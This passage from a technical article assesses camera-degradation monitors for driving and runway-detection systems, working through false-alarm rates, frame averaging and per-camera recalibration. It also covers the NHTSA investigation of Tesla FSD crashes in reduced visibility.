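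New places have an even stronger effect. In the earlier version of the paper, the flow flagged essentially all images from the Indian Driving Dataset, whether it used features from CLIP, DINOv2 or Grounding DINO. The dataset differs from Cityscapes in its streets, vehicles and weather. This monitor would raise an alarm almost continuously in a car on Indian roads, even in clear weather with a clean lens.

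The score was still somewhat informative within those images. Keser and colleagues ran segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, on the Indian images after training them on Cityscapes. They measured accuracy by the overlap between predicted and labelled regions, averaged over classes. For a model with a ResNet-50 backbone, accuracy was 43.6% on all images, 46.9% on the half most similar to Cityscapes and 49.4% on the most similar quarter. The other two models improved by similar amounts. Images that look less like the training data are therefore harder for the model, but discarding three quarters of the images to gain about six points is not worthwhile in a moving car.

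CovariateFlow and the twelve-measure flow of Kees and colleagues also react to new content or new places. The evidence of being unaffected by content is strongest for the degradation head, though the doubt about thresholds still applies.

GradNorm is an older method that scores an image by the gradients it produces in the monitored network. In Keser and colleagues' comparison, it missed 6% of images with dense artificial fog and none with artificial rain, but 94% of those with inserted objects. However, it flagged 57% of the images with real unfamiliar objects, so it would be unreliable on real hazards to treat an alarm from both GradNorm and a flow as a sign of degradation, and an alarm from the flow alone as a sign of a new object.

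### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In their landing study, Dario and colleagues counted how often an alarm coincided with a detector error. They trained a small YOLOv5 detector to find the runway in synthetic images of 22 runways, set aside five more for validation, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or returned a false box, with a strict overlap requirement of 70%. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images by this standard.

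They compared three monitors. The first computes four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and raises an alarm if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. It is similar to the twelve-measure monitor but simpler. The second checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach. The third checks whether the values in the detector's last layer for each predicted box fall within ranges recorded for correct detections. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images, and the last can be calculated from them.

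| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of alarms that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Detector's last layer | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

On these ordinary images, the image-property monitor's alarms were barely better than random. The detector was wrong on 21% of the images the monitor flagged and on 20% of all images. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the detector's errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images it got right.

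The image-property monitor also raised more alarms than expected from its design. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example cutoff for each property. Cutting off 1% at both ends of all four properties would flag at most 8% of images like those in training, but the monitor flagged 19% of the test images. If they used that cutoff, the limits did not generalize well to new runways. Part of the excess may come from test images taken outside the permitted approach, since they had removed such images from the training data.

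They then applied five artificial corruptions at three strengths. The image-property monitor flagged nearly every image with Gaussian noise and every image with medium or strong defocus blur, so it missed almost none of the detector's errors on those images. It flagged 95% of the images in the thickest fog, but the detector was still right on 71% of all images in that fog. About 70% of the alarms in that fog were therefore unnecessary for catching errors, although nearly all of them were correct as fog warnings.

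By contrast, medium-strength frosted-glass blur almost doubled the detector's error rate, to 39%, but the monitor flagged 19% of the images, the same share as without any corruption, and missed 85% of the errors. The four global image properties it uses apparently do not capture this kind of blur until it is strong.

The last-layer monitor was the most informative on ordinary images but nearly useless on images with strong noise. The detector failed on 82% of those noisy images, and the monitor caught only 6% of the failures. A likely reason is that the detector failed silently, returning no boxes for the monitor to check. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out degraded images first and using the last-layer monitor on the rest.

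They consider frequent rejections of corrupted images acceptable because such images are rare in operation. That reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary images, and the same monitor overruled a correct detection on 15% of those. They conclude that current monitors leave a system available too little of the time for safety-critical use. All the test images were synthetic, so the study provides no evidence about real cameras or real fog.

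### False alarms in an hour of driving

Consider a camera that records 25 frames a second, or 90,000 an hour, and suppose that 1% of the frames are as degraded as the strongest COCO corruptions. With the degradation head's miss rate of 8.75% at 5% false alarms, the counts are:

| Frames in one hour | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 900 | 821 |
| Clean | 89,100 | 4,455 |

About 16% of the alarms are correct. If the degradation is as mild as severity 1, correct alarms fall to 663 and false alarms stay at 4,455.

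A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more degraded frames. To reduce false alarms to the number of correct ones, 821, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.9%, assuming misses did not increase. To reduce them to one frame an hour, the rate would have to be about 0.001%. The 5,000 clean COCO validation images are too few to verify a rate that low. A monitor with no false alarms on those images could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to 0.06% at 95% confidence, or about 53 falsely flagged frames an hour.

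The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. Hodge and colleagues ask developers to plan before deployment what the system does immediately after an alert and how they will assess and correct the cause. An unnecessary second exposure does almost no harm, and slightly lowering the detector's confidence threshold adds a few false boxes. But if the system handed control to a driver every minute for no reason, the driver would soon learn to ignore the warning. A system could use a low alert threshold for the less disruptive responses and a much higher one for the handover.

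### Averaging over frames

The obvious repair is to average the score over, say, 25 frames, or one second. This works very well if the frames vary independently. Suppose instead that any two frames in the window have a correlation of ρ and that each score has a standard deviation of σ. The average of n frames then has a standard deviation of

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term shrinks as the window grows, but the first does not. If clean scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold stays where it gave 5% false alarms on single frames, the results for 25 frames are:

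| Correlation between frames | Standard deviation of the average | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.72σ | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.95σ | 4.2% |

At a correlation of 0.9, about 3,700 falsely flagged frames an hour remain. Averaging removes brief disturbances, such as one frame blurred by a pothole. It hardly helps when the view is unusual, such as when the car follows the blank rear of a lorry, because every frame in the window then has the same high score.

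Grouping consecutive alarms into one warning makes them less of a nuisance. If false alarms typically last two seconds, the 4,455 frames become 89 warnings an hour, or one every 40 seconds, which is still far too many for a driver.

The same applies to missed frames. The head misses 79 of the 900 degraded frames. Averaging recovers them if they are scattered among detected frames, but not if they form a single three-second stretch. Becker and colleagues tested only single frames and say that video needs its own evaluation, so the correlation between the scores of successive frames in real driving is unknown.

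### Recalibrating for each camera

Recalibrating the threshold on clean images from a new camera corrects a constant offset in the scores. If all the camera's frames score one standard deviation higher, raising the threshold by the same amount restores the 5% false-alarm rate. This requires frames confirmed to be clean, but no labelled failures.

Recalibration can't improve the separation between clean and degraded images. If the head has an AUROC of 65% for rain on one camera, any threshold that avoids false alarms will miss most of the rain. The 5% is also only an average over the calibration frames. A monitor that raises false alarms on 1% of daytime frames and 41% of night frames meets the target if a tenth of the frames were taken at night, but is unusable at night. Separate thresholds for day and night would help with that particular difference.

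Repeating the calibration automatically also carries a risk. As dirt builds up on a lens over weeks, it appears in recent frames, and a monitor whose threshold is reset on those frames would classify a dirty lens as normal.

### Crashes in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises, is supposed to detect camera degradation. On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into FSD's behaviour in poor visibility after four reported crashes. The opening record, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA set out to learn whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, and whether there had been similar crashes.

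NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It is now examining whether FSD's degradation detection system can recognize a degraded state and alert the driver with enough time to respond. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that Tesla introduced the system when it began to give up radar in mid-2021. Without radar, FSD relies on the driver when a camera is blinded. The NHTSA file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and Just Auto reports that the agency is looking at six more.

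Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's findings so far. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some of them, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the detection system after a fatal crash, but an analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

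In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA still referred to a potential failure and asked for more data, so the agency had reached no final conclusion by then.

None of the studies above tested Tesla's system, so the crashes can't help rank the three kinds of monitor. They do suggest that a monitor must warn the driver early enough to act, which AUROC on single frames doesn't measure. At 30 metres a second, a driver who needs five seconds to take over travels 150 metres first, and averaging over one second can add as much as 30 metres. In thickening fog, a useful alarm has to sound while the fog is still light. Without weather training, the degradation head was weakest in light weather, where the flow on Grounding DINO's features also missed 36% of the artificially fogged images.

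The crash reports also cannot give a miss rate. They leave out drives on which the system warned the driver in time or warned without cause. According to the findings Jalopnik quotes, limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes.
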